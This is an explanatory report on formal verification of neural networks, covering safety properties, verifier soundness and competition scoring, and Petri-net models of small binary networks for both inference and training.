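# Formal verification of neural networks: Petri nets, other formal models, and the limits of scale

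## What it means to prove that a neural network is safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. The practice is almost as old as the programmable computer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and always gives the right answer. Chip makers now verify processor designs, and programmers have written machine-checked proofs for a C compiler and an operating-system kernel. Since the early 2010s, researchers have been trying to do the same for neural networks, the trained programs that recognise images, generate text and, in some designs, help steer vehicles and aircraft.

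Training produces a neural network as a long list of numbers, and reading them seldom reveals what the network will do on an untested input. But a trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so an exact statement about it is either true or false, and one can look for a proof. The main difficulty is size, because a method that settles everything about a handful of neurons may never finish on a few thousand.

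### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the sum. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the work of layer i as

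z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_{i−1} is the output of the layer before, W_i holds the weights, b_i the biases, and σ_i is the activation function. Chaining the layers together gives one function f from inputs to outputs. Verification starts after training, when the weights no longer change.

The ReLU activation function returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The sign activation function returns +1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative.

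*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small ReLU network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The output is the sum of the first two minus the third, and it always equals the larger of the two inputs. Two cases are enough to prove this for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2, so the output is x2 plus the value of the first neuron. If x1 is at least x2, the first neuron adds x1 − x2 and the output is x1. Otherwise it adds nothing and the output is x2.

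Bollig also gives a network with the same shape as the maximum network, but with weights such as 0.33 and −0.1. It returns 3.049 on the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9), and 92.79 on (4, 93). Anyone who had tried only those three pairs would take it for a slightly noisy copy of the maximum network. But on (−5, −3) all three hidden neurons return zero, so the output is the bias of the last layer, 0.07, instead of the larger input, −3.

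A binary neural network uses Sign as its activation function and only −1 and +1 as weights, so it needs little memory and suits small devices. Each neuron's weighted sum can take very few values. With two inputs, each −1 or +1, and no bias, the sum is always −2, 0 or +2. The sum is often 0, so Sign needs a rule for that case. *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (Tarraf, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets Sign(0) to +1, and *From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in its worked example.

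### Safety as a statement about inputs and outputs

Turing could say exactly what his routine should compute. Nobody can do that for a network that recognises dogs, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could define a picture of a dog mathematically would probably not need the network. Verification therefore aims at narrower statements. Choose a set X of allowed inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs. A safety property is the statement

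for every x in X, f(x) is not in S.

Liu and colleagues, among others, specify the permitted outputs instead, which is equivalent. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses an unsafe output set, as this report does. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network violates the property. For instance, let X be all pairs of negative numbers and S all positive outputs. The maximum network satisfies this property, but the look-alike violates it, with (−5, −3) as a counterexample.

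Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes the network's classification. For example, a network might correctly label an image of a handwritten 7, made of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. X is then every image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original brightness, and S is every output in which some other digit scores at least as high as 7. The property is local because it covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so each further image needs its own proof.

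Other properties come from the network's task. Suppose a network advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Albarghouthi cites the sensible rule that the network should recommend a right turn if the other aircraft approaches from the left. X is every combination of speeds, distances and angles that counts as an approach from the left, and S is every output that recommends anything other than a right turn. The networks of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu have become a common test case for such rules.

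### Testing, attacking and proving

Testing runs the network on a sample of X. For the handwritten 7, that sample can only be a tiny fraction of X. Even if brightness moves in steps of 1/255, every pixel has at least 26 permitted values, which makes more than 10^1,100 allowed images. With real-valued inputs there are infinitely many. Very small binary networks can be tested on every possible input, which amounts to a proof. The one that Chan and colleagues study has two inputs and so only four input pairs to test. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations.

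A more sophisticated test follows the network's gradients toward inputs that might change its answer. A counterexample disproves the safety property, but failing to find one shows very little, even though people tend to treat a network that withstood an attack as safe. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) illustrates this with a small construction. The property is that f(x) is at most 0 for every x between 0 and 1, but it is false because f equals 1 on a small part of that interval. The search can still miss that part with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. If the part is a millionth of the interval, a thousand random samples will all miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

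A proof has to cover all of X, including the corners where no sample landed. The programs that look for such proofs are verifiers, and two standards apply to them. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The answers that matter are these:

| The property in fact | The verifier returns | Consequence |
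|---|---|---|
| holds | "proved" | Correct. |
| holds | "unknown" | A safe network goes without its proof. An incomplete verifier can end here however long it runs. |
| holds | "violated" | A false alarm. Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes it. |
| fails | a counterexample | Correct, and anyone can check it by running the network. |
| fails | "unknown" | The fault stays hidden, but nobody holds a false proof. |
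| fails | "proved" | The verifier is unsound. Engineers may install a network that they wrongly believe safe. |

Even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when its time runs out, so completeness partly describes what the tool could do with unlimited computing resources. Soundness matters more, and the scoring in the annual competition for these tools reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer, so one false "proved" cancels fifteen correct answers.

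The penalty exists because a verifier with sound mathematics can still give unsound answers if its code has a bug, and people may not notice on hard problems that no other tool can settle. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou returned "proved" on every instance of one benchmark, and those results later turned out to be unsound. In response, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from deliberately false properties. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting attack everywhere else, then kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Because they discarded the ones that attacks did find, this figure doesn't measure how often attacks fail in ordinary use, but it does show that attacks can miss real counterexamples.

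Zhou and colleagues then ran four well-known verifiers on the false properties. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, returned "proved" on some. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both used, which gave wrong bounds without warning for one type of layer when two of the layer's settings differed. The developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown.

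### From safety to reachability

Verification of hardware and software often begins with a formal model, a mathematical object that has exact rules of behaviour and stands in for the real system during the proof. A state is a full description of the model at one moment. The rules determine which states can follow each state, and a state is reachable if they allow the model to get there from its starting state.

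For example, suppose a road crossing has two traffic lights, each either red or green. There are four conceivable states, and the unsafe one has both lights green. If both lights start red, and a light can turn green only while the other is red and stays red, the model can reach only the other three states. Checking those three proves that under these rules the lights will never both be green, however long they run.

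The same method works for a neural network. The model starts with no inputs set, and each input can then take any allowed value. Each later step computes one product, sum or activation in the network. A bad state is one in which the input lies in X and the output lies in S. The safety property holds exactly when the model cannot reach a bad state. Because each input can take any allowed value, a search of all reachable states covers all of X. If the search reaches a bad state, the path to it contains the counterexample input and every step of the computation from that input to the forbidden output. Chan and colleagues frame the problem this way for a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places and the positions of the tokens make up the state.

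Researchers have taken two routes to verification. One searches a model's states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The other works on the network's own equations, mainly using constraint solving and bounds.

Constraint solving turns each neuron into a condition. For a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output y, the condition is that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all these conditions, with the input in X and the output in S. If no such values exist, the property holds. If some do, they contain a counterexample. The search is hard because s neurons that could go either way give up to 2^s combinations to rule out. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problems as NP-complete, which means that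 no known method solves all of them quickly.

A verifier can use less computation by finding limits that each neuron cannot exceed instead of solving for exact values. For example, suppose the maximum network has both inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1.5 are forbidden. ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1, ReLU(x2) is at most 1, and ReLU(−x2) is 0, so the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation ignores that the first two neurons cannot both equal 1 at the same time. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown" even though the network is safe, which makes the method incomplete, though it is still sound.

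Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x2 is at most 0.5, the two neurons are at most 1 and 0.5. If x2 is at least 0.5, they are at most 0.5 and 1. Either way the output cannot exceed 1.5, so the property holds. König and colleagues describe the general procedure, called branch and bound, in which a verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot yet decide. Splitting can make the method complete, but the number of cases may again grow exponentially.

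### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property as written. If the property allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1, the proof does not cover a change of 0.11 or a slightly rotated 7. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a network that labels every image as a 7 is locally robust around all of them. For the aircraft rule, somebody has to decide which angles count as "from the left" and at what distance the rule starts to apply. Albarghouthi thinks this takes an expert in collision avoidance, who might still miss cases, and agrees with those who consider specification harder than verification.

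Requirements must also be translated into terms of the network's inputs. People state requirements in units such as feet and degrees, but the network receives a list of numbers that other software has prepared. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between a property of the network and the property that the whole program needs the "embedding gap". Closing this gap requires further proofs about the software that prepares the network's inputs and the software that uses its outputs.

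A proof about a formal model applies to the network only if the model is faithful, meaning that it computes the same function. One can check this directly for a network with four possible inputs, but when there are too many inputs to check, someone has to prove that the translation from network to model is correct. Without that proof, the result is established only for the model.

Working on the network's own equations avoids that translation but leaves a smaller one, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers and computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound for the same network as a computer runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this problem by verifying the program that runs, including its rounding.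 As a compromise, the organisers of the 2026 competition ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment, according to Ladner and colleagues. A counterexample whose output missed the forbidden set by at most 0.0001 still earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

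## A two-input network written as a Petri net

Chan and colleagues rewrote a trained binary neural network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output as a Petri net. The network has six weights and computes exclusive or (XOR), so its output is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they are equal. The example is small enough to show every step of the translation, though the proof itself is no achievement because anyone could check such a network by hand. Searching the net returns a record of the computation as well as a yes or no.

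### Places, tokens and the firing rule

Carl Adam Petri introduced Petri nets in his doctoral thesis to describe systems in which several things happen at once. A net consists of places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as squares. Arcs, drawn as arrows, lead only from places to transitions or from transitions to places. Places hold tokens. A marking is the number of tokens in each place, and it represents the state of the net.

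A transition is enabled when every place with an arc into it holds at least one token. An enabled transition can fire, which removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's outgoing arcs lead to. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p before transition t fires, the number afterwards is

M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p),

where W(p, t) is 1 if an arc leads from p to t and 0 otherwise, and W(t, p) is 1 if an arc leads from t to p and 0 otherwise. Transitions that fire one after another form a firing sequence. A marking is reachable if some firing sequence leads to it from the initial marking.

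The two traffic lights at the road crossing make a small net with four places: "light 1 red", "light 1 green", "light 2 red" and "light 2 green". At the start, the two red places each hold one token. The transition that turns light 1 green takes one token from each red place, adds one to "light 1 green" and puts the other back in "light 2 red". A read arc takes a token and returns it at once like this, so the transition depends on the token without using it up. While light 1 is green, "light 1 red" is empty, so the matching transition for light 2 is not enabled. The net can reach three markings, and none of them has both lights green.

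No place in this net ever holds more than one token, so the net is 1-safe. Adobbati and Mikulski (2023), in *Analysing Multi-Agent Systems using 1-safe Petri Nets*, point out that each place in such a net works as a statement that is true when the place holds a token and false when it is empty. This suits a binary network, because one place can stand for "x1 is −1" and another for "x1 is +1", and whichever place holds a token gives the value of x1.

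ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, lists a network's operations but leaves another program to carry them out. A Petri net also includes a rule for what can happen next, so one can search it directly. Chan and colleagues also prefer Petri nets to combinations of automata, which usually represent simultaneous steps by listing every order in which they could occur, whereas two transitions in a Petri net that share no places are independent.

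### Building the net

The network has no biases. Hidden neuron 1 has the weights −1 and +1, hidden neuron 2 has +1 and −1, and both output weights are −1. Written as equations, with h1 and h2 for the results of the hidden neurons and y for the prediction,

h1 = Sign(−x1 + x2),
h2 = Sign(x1 − x2),
y = Sign(−h1 − h2),

where Sign(0) is +1. The translation gives every quantity in these equations one place for each value it can take, and every operation its own small piece of net.

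A loader sets each input through one of two "set" transitions, one for −1 and one for +1. The loader can read a stored list of examples, but for verification either transition may fire, so the search covers every combination of inputs. The transition that fires puts one token in a value place, where it stays as a record of the input, and one in a multiplication place of each neuron. Neurons 1 and 2 therefore have their own copies of x1 and x2 and don't compete for them. The transition *features_ready* can fire and start the multiplications only after both inputs have values.

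A Petri net has no convenient way to multiply, so the translation uses something like a multiplication table, with one transition for each of the four combinations of input and weight. For example, the transition for −1 times +1 consumes the start token from the loader and the token for an input of −1, reads the token for a weight of +1, and puts a token in the place for a product of −1.

The initial marking sets the weights. Each weight has two places, one of which holds a token. The multiplications only read that token, so it never moves, and only two of the four transitions in each multiplication can ever fire. With six weights, 12 of the net's 24 multiplication transitions never fire. Including them lets the same piece of net serve for any weight, and changing a weight from −1 to +1 only requires moving one token.

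Addition works the same way. Two products can combine in four ways, so there are four transitions, which lead to three places for the sums −2, 0 and +2. The transitions for +1 plus −1 and for −1 plus +1 both lead to the place for 0. Sign needs only three transitions, one for each sum. The transition for −2 leads to the place for −1, and those for 0 and +2 lead to the place for +1. Another multiplication then applies the neuron's output weight.

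The output layer adds the results of the two neurons and applies Sign once more, which puts a token in one of two prediction places. When the calculation ends, the loader clears the value places and the cycle starts again with new inputs.

Going by this description, each hidden neuron takes 19 transitions: eight for the two products, four for the sum, three for Sign and four for the output weight. The output layer takes seven. Together, the two hidden neurons and the output layer account for 45 of the net's 60 transitions. The other 15 load inputs, clear them and keep the cycle going. The net has 66 places. Because the method needs a place for every value, it works only for networks whose quantities take few values. Chan and colleagues think it might extend to networks with weights of a few bits, but it could not handle the real-valued maximum network.

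### Following the tokens

If both inputs are −1, neuron 1 multiplies x1 by the weight −1, which puts a token in the place for the product +1. It then multiplies x2 by the weight +1, which puts a token in the place for −1. The summation takes both tokens and puts one in the place for 0, Sign moves it to +1, and the output weight changes that to −1. Neuron 2 has the opposite input weights, so its products are −1 and +1, which also add up to 0 and lead to −1. The output layer adds −1 and −1 to get −2, and the final token lands in the place for a prediction of −1.

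The table shows which value's place receives a token at each step, for this input and for the input that differs only in x2.

| Step | Input (−1, −1) | Input (−1, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: x1 times −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: x2 times +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: sum | 0 | +2 |
| Neuron 1: Sign | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: times output weight −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: x1 times +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: x2 times −1 | +1 | −1 |
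| Neuron 2: sum | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron 2: Sign | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: times output weight −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Output: sum | −2 | 0 |
| Output: Sign | −1 | +1 |

The table lists the steps of neuron 1 before those of neuron 2, but the net does not require that order. A summation must wait for both of its products, and the output layer must wait for both neurons. Otherwise the two neurons run independently, so the twelve steps can occur in 1,008 different orders for a single input.

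### Checking the net against the network

Chan and colleagues first ran the net on each of the four possible inputs and got the same predictions as an ordinary software version of the network. Testing every input would be enough for a conventional program, but each run of the net follows only one of many possible firing orders, and another order might end in a different prediction. A token left over from one input might also interfere with the next.

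To rule this out, they searched the net for any reachable marking that pairs an input with the wrong prediction. Write x1⁻ for "the place for x1 = −1 holds a token", Pred⁺ for "the place for a prediction of +1 holds a token", and so on. The wrong markings are then the ones that satisfy

(x1⁻ and x2⁻ and Pred⁺) or (x1⁺ and x2⁻ and Pred⁻) or (x1⁻ and x2⁺ and Pred⁻) or (x1⁺ and x2⁺ and Pred⁺).

The multiplications use up their own copies of the inputs, but the tokens in the value places stay until the reset, so a single marking shows both the input and the prediction. The search found the condition unsatisfiable, so no reachable marking meets it, whatever the firing order or number of cycles.

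The opposite queries, which search for each input paired with its correct prediction, were all satisfiable. This check was needed because if a misplaced arc had stopped the net before it made any prediction, the query for wrong outputs would still have been unsatisfiable. Each query took less than 0.1 seconds.

Tarraf and colleagues built and searched the net in Workcraft, a graphical tool for drawing and simulating Petri nets and related models. A user draws places as circles and transitions as squares, connects them with arcs, and clicks enabled transitions to fire them. Large nets are hard to read when every arc is drawn, so Workcraft can replace a place's arcs with a text label, which Tarraf and colleagues note changes only the drawing.

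Workcraft verifies nets with a program named MPSat. Users describe the markings they want to find, using a small language called REACH that can refer to the net's places and transitions. For example, Workcraft's *REACH language* page expresses a deadlock, a marking in which no transition can fire, as the condition that every transition has at least one empty input place. According to Workcraft's *Verification of temporal properties of asynchronous systems*, every REACH query describes a bad state, as this one does. If a reachable marking meets the condition, MPSat returns a firing sequence that leads to it, which the user can play back in the simulator.

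MPSat builds an unfolding prefix, a finite record of which events can occur in the net and which must come before others, instead of listing the markings one by one. Workcraft's *MPSat command line options* include a choice between two SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, so a query about a Petri net also goes to a constraint solver.

An "unsatisfiable" answer requires more trust than a firing sequence, because anyone can replay the sequence to check it, while "unsatisfiable" relies on the tool being correct. Workcraft's *Circuit synthesis* page, which covers the use of MPSat to design circuits, describes MPSat as a complex program that may have bugs and advises users to verify the circuits it produces. The risk is small here because there are only four possible input pairs, and the runs on all four agree with the query's answer.

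The check establishes only that the net is faithful to the reference network, which may not itself compute the intended function. Faithfulness depends on details such as the value of Sign(0). Chan and colleagues set it to −1 in their general definition of a binary network, but their net and worked example use +1. The discrepancy looks like a slip, but it affects every prediction in this network. When Sign(0) is +1, the output sum is always −2 or 0, so every prediction of +1 comes from Sign(0). If Sign(0) were −1, all four predictions would flip, and the network would return +1 when its inputs are equal. A net built with one rule would therefore be unfaithful to a network that uses the other, even if every weight matched.

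### Finding the neuron that changed the decision

A safety engineer may want to know more than whether a property holds. Chan and colleagues give the example of a binary network in a self-driving car that decides which parts of the view are drivable. When the network makes a mistake, the engineer has to find out which inputs and internal steps led to it, and whether it will recur.

They demonstrate this with the two inputs in the table. Flipping x2 changes the prediction from −1 to +1, so the network is not locally robust around (−1, −1) if one input may be flipped. (An XOR network is never robust at this distance, since flipping either input always changes the answer.) They obtained the trace by querying whether the flipped input could reach the opposite prediction, and MPSat returned the firing sequence that reaches it. They then compared this sequence with the one for the original input.

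The new x2 changes the sums in both neurons. In neuron 1 the sum rises from 0 to +2, but Sign returns +1 for both values, so the neuron's result stays the same. In neuron 2 the sum falls from 0 to −2, so Sign returns −1 instead of +1. This changes the neuron's contribution to the output from −1 to +1 and raises the output sum from −2 to 0. The paper concludes that for this input the decision depends on x2 only through neuron 2.

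Comparing the two runs takes some interpretation. Nine of the twelve transitions differ, including three in neuron 1, so a list of differences would not identify neuron 2 as the one that changes the decision. One has to follow the change forward and see where it stops. The result also holds only for this pair of inputs. If x1 is flipped instead, from (−1, −1) to (+1, −1), neuron 1 changes the decision and neuron 2 absorbs the change.

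Chan and colleagues go further and say that constraint-based verifiers cannot expose this structure. They say a solver would report only that the flipped input gives a different output. Such tools usually print only that, but the solution the solver finds can contain more. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) translates a binary network into a logical formula by joining the formulas for successive blocks of layers, with variables for the values that pass between them. Any solution therefore includes the result of every hidden neuron as well as the input. The paper's initial version of the formula also has a variable for each neuron's weighted sum. Solving it for the two inputs in the table gives +1 for neuron 1 both times, while neuron 2 changes from +1 to −1.

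The paper responds that activation values show only what each neuron returned, whereas the firing sequence shows which transitions fired and in what order, and so shows that the prediction depends on neuron 2's Sign step and that neuron 1's Sign step absorbed the change. This is a fair point about convenience, because MPSat returns the steps already connected, while an engineer with a list of values has to work out the connections.

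But in a feed-forward network, the weights already show which neuron feeds which, and anyone with the weights and the values can redo the sums. A neuron that returns the same value both times cannot have passed the change on. The order of firing adds little, because the order between a step in neuron 1 and a step in neuron 2 is arbitrary, and the network's wiring already fixes the order within a chain of dependent steps. The trace presents this information conveniently, but a solver can provide all of it.

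Verifiers can also help find the parts of a network responsible for its output on many inputs at once. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method for finding a small set of neurons or image filters that reproduces a network's output scores, within a chosen tolerance, when the other parts are set to zero. The method joins the full and reduced networks into one larger network with a shared input. It then removes parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier α,β-CROWN can prove that the two networks' scores stay within the tolerance for every input in a region.

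On images of handwritten digits, the sets found this way averaged about 16 neurons and took around ten minutes each to find. Testing sampled inputs instead of constructing a proof took a third of a second and gave sets of about 13 neurons, but only 19 percent of those sets held across the whole region. Finding these sets is different from finding which neuron flipped between two particular inputs, but the results suggest that constraint-based tools can be used to locate where in a network a decision comes from.

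Chan and colleagues also hope to use traces to find where two separately trained networks diverge, and say that constraint-based verifiers cannot express this question. Narodytska and colleagues' method can already search for an input on which two networks give different answers, and any solution it finds would contain the internal values of both. The hard part is probably matching the neurons of one network to those of the other, which a Petri net does not do either.

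### The missing theorem

The check covers one network. Chan and colleagues have not yet proved that the translation produces a faithful net for every binary network it accepts.

Comparable theorems exist for other translations. Adobbati and Mikulski translate systems of several interacting agents into 1-safe nets and prove that the resulting net always behaves like the original system. Their proof first matches the system's starting state to the initial marking. It then shows that whenever a state and a marking match, the same steps are possible in both and lead to another matching state and marking. The correspondence therefore holds for systems of any size. Their task was easier, though, because their systems already consist of states and steps, whereas a neural network is a formula, and its net passes through many markings that have no counterpart in that formula.

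Chan and colleagues propose a proof by structural induction, which would show that each small piece of the net is correct and that connecting correct pieces gives a correct whole. They expect the connections between concurrent pieces to be the difficult part. For example, a summation must receive exactly one product for each of the neuron's inputs, all from the same cycle, whatever order the multiplications fire in.

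Until then, each new network needs its own check, which weakens the case for using the Petri net for verification. The check used here compares the net with the reference network on every combination of inputs. Wherever that is feasible, one could test the safety property directly on the reference network, without the net. If there are too many combinations to check, the net's faithfulness remains unproved. Twenty binary inputs already have about a million combinations, and 784 binary pixels have more than 10^236.

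A theorem would remove this problem but would not reduce the computation the search needs. In earlier work on Tsetlin machines, which are learning systems built from simple automata, the same group found that software could construct nets for data with many input features. They have not yet automated the construction for binary networks, and they compared the two traces by hand. They expect the search to be the bottleneck, because the number of reachable markings can grow much faster than the net. They consider dedicated verifiers for binary networks the better choice for checking properties of inputs and outputs at scale, and offer the net as a complement for engineers who have access to the network and want to trace an unexpected decision or follow a fault through it.

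## A Petri net that also models training

The weights in the two-input net never change. In February 2026, Tarraf and colleagues had already published a much larger net that also models how the network learns its weights. This is unusual because most verification starts after training. In principle, an engineer could use such a net to trace a decision back through the weights to the training example that last changed them.

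The network has the same shape as before, with six weights, and learns XOR from four examples (00, 01, 10 and 11). It adjusts its weights after each example, and one pass through all four is an epoch. Because the inputs are 0 and 1, an input times a weight can also be 0, so the part of the Petri net that adds two products needs nine transitions instead of four.

### Why a binary network trains with real numbers

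Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, but a binary weight can only flip. Each example gives a noisy estimate of which way a weight should move, and the noise averages out only if the estimates accumulate. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) therefore keeps a real-valued weight for each binary one and describes this as likely necessary for gradient descent to work at all. Training updates the real-valued weight, and the Sign function converts it to the −1 or +1 that the network uses.

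Tarraf and colleagues measure the error with the hinge loss. If z is the output sum and y the expected output, the loss is

L = max(0, 1 − y·z).

The output sum is −2, 0 or +2. The loss is 0 if the sum has the right sign, 1 if the sum is 0, and 3 if it has the wrong sign. Each weight w then moves against its gradient g, which is the direction in which the loss rises:

w_new = w − η·g.

The learning rate η sets the step size and can be any of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The sign function is flat everywhere except at 0, where it jumps, so its true gradient gives no direction for the step. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1 if the real-valued weight lies between −1 and +1, and as 0 otherwise.

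For example, suppose the input is 01, the output sum is 0 and one hidden neuron has returned +1. The expected output is +1, so the loss is 1, and the gradient for that neuron's output weight is −1. With a learning rate of 0.6, a real weight of −0.9 rises to −0.3, but the binary weight is still −1 and the network behaves as before. A second step of the same size raises the real weight to +0.3, which flips the binary weight to +1. The first step contributes to this flip only because the −0.3 was stored.

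The prediction in this example was already correct, because Sign(0) is +1, but training changed the weight anyway. No setting of the six binary weights avoids this, because each hidden neuron's contribution can match the expected output on at most three of the four inputs. Even a network that gets all four right therefore has an average loss of at least 0.5.

### Subtraction with tokens

The update rule subtracts one real number from another, and the net has to do this with tokens. Tarraf and colleagues give each bit of a 32-bit weight two places, one for 0 and one for 1, so a weight takes 64 places. Giving every possible value its own place would take about 4.3 billion.

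The bits follow IEEE 754, the standard format for real numbers in computers. Bit 31 holds the sign, the next eight bits hold the exponent e, and the last 23 hold the mantissa m, the digits after the binary point. Apart from zero and some extremely small numbers, the value is

±1.m × 2^(e − 127).

The net computes the binary weight from these bits. A sign bit of 0 gives +1. A sign bit of 1 gives −1 if any other bit is 1, and +1 if all the others are 0, since the number is then zero. A negative weight usually has several bits equal to 1, which enables several transitions at once. They all lead to −1, and an extra place with a single token ensures that only one of them fires.

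Suppose the weight is 0.75 and the step η·g is 0.5, so the result should be 0.25. In binary, the two numbers are 1.1 × 2^−1 and 1.0 × 2^−1. The net first compares them bit by bit from bit 30 downward. The exponents are equal, but the first mantissa bit is 1 for the weight and 0 for the step. Both numbers are positive, so the weight is larger and the result is positive.

Next, the net lines up the binary points by shifting each mantissa one position to the right, which gives 0.11 and 0.10. The bits move one at a time, each only after its neighbour has finished, so no place ever receives two tokens. The weight has 24 extra bits at the lower end to hold digits that are shifted out, and any digits shifted beyond those bits are lost.

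The subtraction then runs from the lowest bit to the highest, with a carry of 0 or 1 between columns. Tarraf and colleagues use the "Austrian" method because it is easier to build as a net. It carries a 1 forward to the next digit being subtracted instead of borrowing from the number above. The result is 0.01. The net shifts this left twice, until the leading digit is 1, and subtracts 2 from 127 to get the new exponent, 125. The updated weight is 1.0 × 2^−2, or 0.25.

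Tarraf and colleagues keep all weights between −2 and +2 so that they don't have to build the alignment shift in both directions. The six weights update concurrently, and the next example loads only after all six have finished.

### The size of the net

The table gives the size of the whole net and of some of its segments, the small nets that each perform one operation. The total is the number of places, transitions and arcs combined.

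| Segment | Places | Transitions | Arcs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Sum of two products | 5 | 9 | 27 | 41 |
| Hinge loss | 10 | 12 | 42 | 64 |
| Straight-through estimator, one weight | 3 | 31 | 476 | 510 |
| Storing and binarising one weight | 67 | 95 | 532 | 694 |
| Updating one weight | 1,256 | 1,912 | 10,642 | 13,810 |
| Whole net | 8,243 | 12,598 | 71,370 | 92,211 |

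The six update segments make up about 90 percent of the net. The whole net has about 125 times as many places and 210 times as many transitions as Chan and colleagues' inference net.

Most of the extra size comes from floating-point arithmetic, which some learning systems do not need. The group had started with one such system, the Tsetlin machine. Chan, Wheeldon and colleagues modelled its complete behaviour, including its learning, as a 1-safe net in *Design of Event-Driven Tsetlin Machines Using Safe Petri Nets* (2024). They ran the net for a set number of epochs and measured its accuracy. An earlier hardware design, *Self-timed Reinforcement Learning using Tsetlin Machine* (2021), had used drawings that resemble Petri nets, but only as informal illustrations.

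*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced these machines as a way to learn logical formulas. A suitable formula for XOR is (P and not Q) or (not P and Q). Teams of small automata decide which inputs and negated inputs belong in each bracket. Each automaton has 2N states in a row. It chooses one action, such as leaving an input out, in the first N states and the opposite action in the other N. A reward moves it one state away from the middle, and a penalty moves it one state towards the middle or across it. If N is 3, a penalty in state 3 moves the automaton to state 4 and changes its action.

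The automaton's only memory is one integer, which learning raises or lowers by 1. A Petri net can represent this integer with a row of 2N places and one token that moves between neighbouring places. The inputs and outputs are bits, and there are no gradients to compute. Petri Nets 2026's *Accepted Papers* lists ANIMATE, the group's software for constructing such nets.

Binary networks may not need real-valued weights for training either. In *BEP*, Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues (2025) train them with hidden integer weights. The sign of each integer gives the binary weight, and training only moves the integer up or down, much as in a Tsetlin automaton. A Petri net of this method could omit floating-point subtraction, but it would need other segments, such as one to choose which neurons to correct.

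In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, Bonin (2026) replaced the 32-bit weight with a buffer of 2 to 8 bits in language models with binary weights. With 8 bits, a small character-level model's final loss was within 1.7 percent of the standard method's. Bonin still computes real-valued gradients, so this would simplify only part of the arithmetic. Both results suggest that much of the net's size comes from the training method that Tarraf and colleagues modeled.

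### What the checks established

Tarraf and colleagues report that the net passed every check on the individual segments, on the inference and training parts, and on the whole. They list a method for each property:

| Property | Method |
|---|---|
| No place ever holds more than one token (1-safeness) | Workcraft's default check |
| The net never gets stuck (deadlock-freedom) | MPSat |
| Tokens pass correctly between segments | Simulation |
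| Steps occur in the right causal order | Simulation |
| Segments combine correctly | Mathematical equations |
| Only one of several competing transitions fires | Extra places in the design |
| The net can return to earlier markings | Simulation and design choice |

Only 1-safeness and deadlock-freedom were checked with tools that can cover every reachable marking. The paper gives no running times or state counts for these checks, so the result for the whole net is hard to assess. The starting weights alone have 186 freely chosen bits, and a proof has to account for all of the roughly 10^56 combinations.

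The simulated properties have weaker support, because each simulation follows one firing order from one set of starting weights. The design does guarantee some of the causal order. For example, the loss segment cannot start before it receives a token for the output sum. But simulation can only test a sample of weight combinations, so it cannot show that the right token arrives for all of them. The last property holds only partly, as expected, because training changes the weights and may never restore them.

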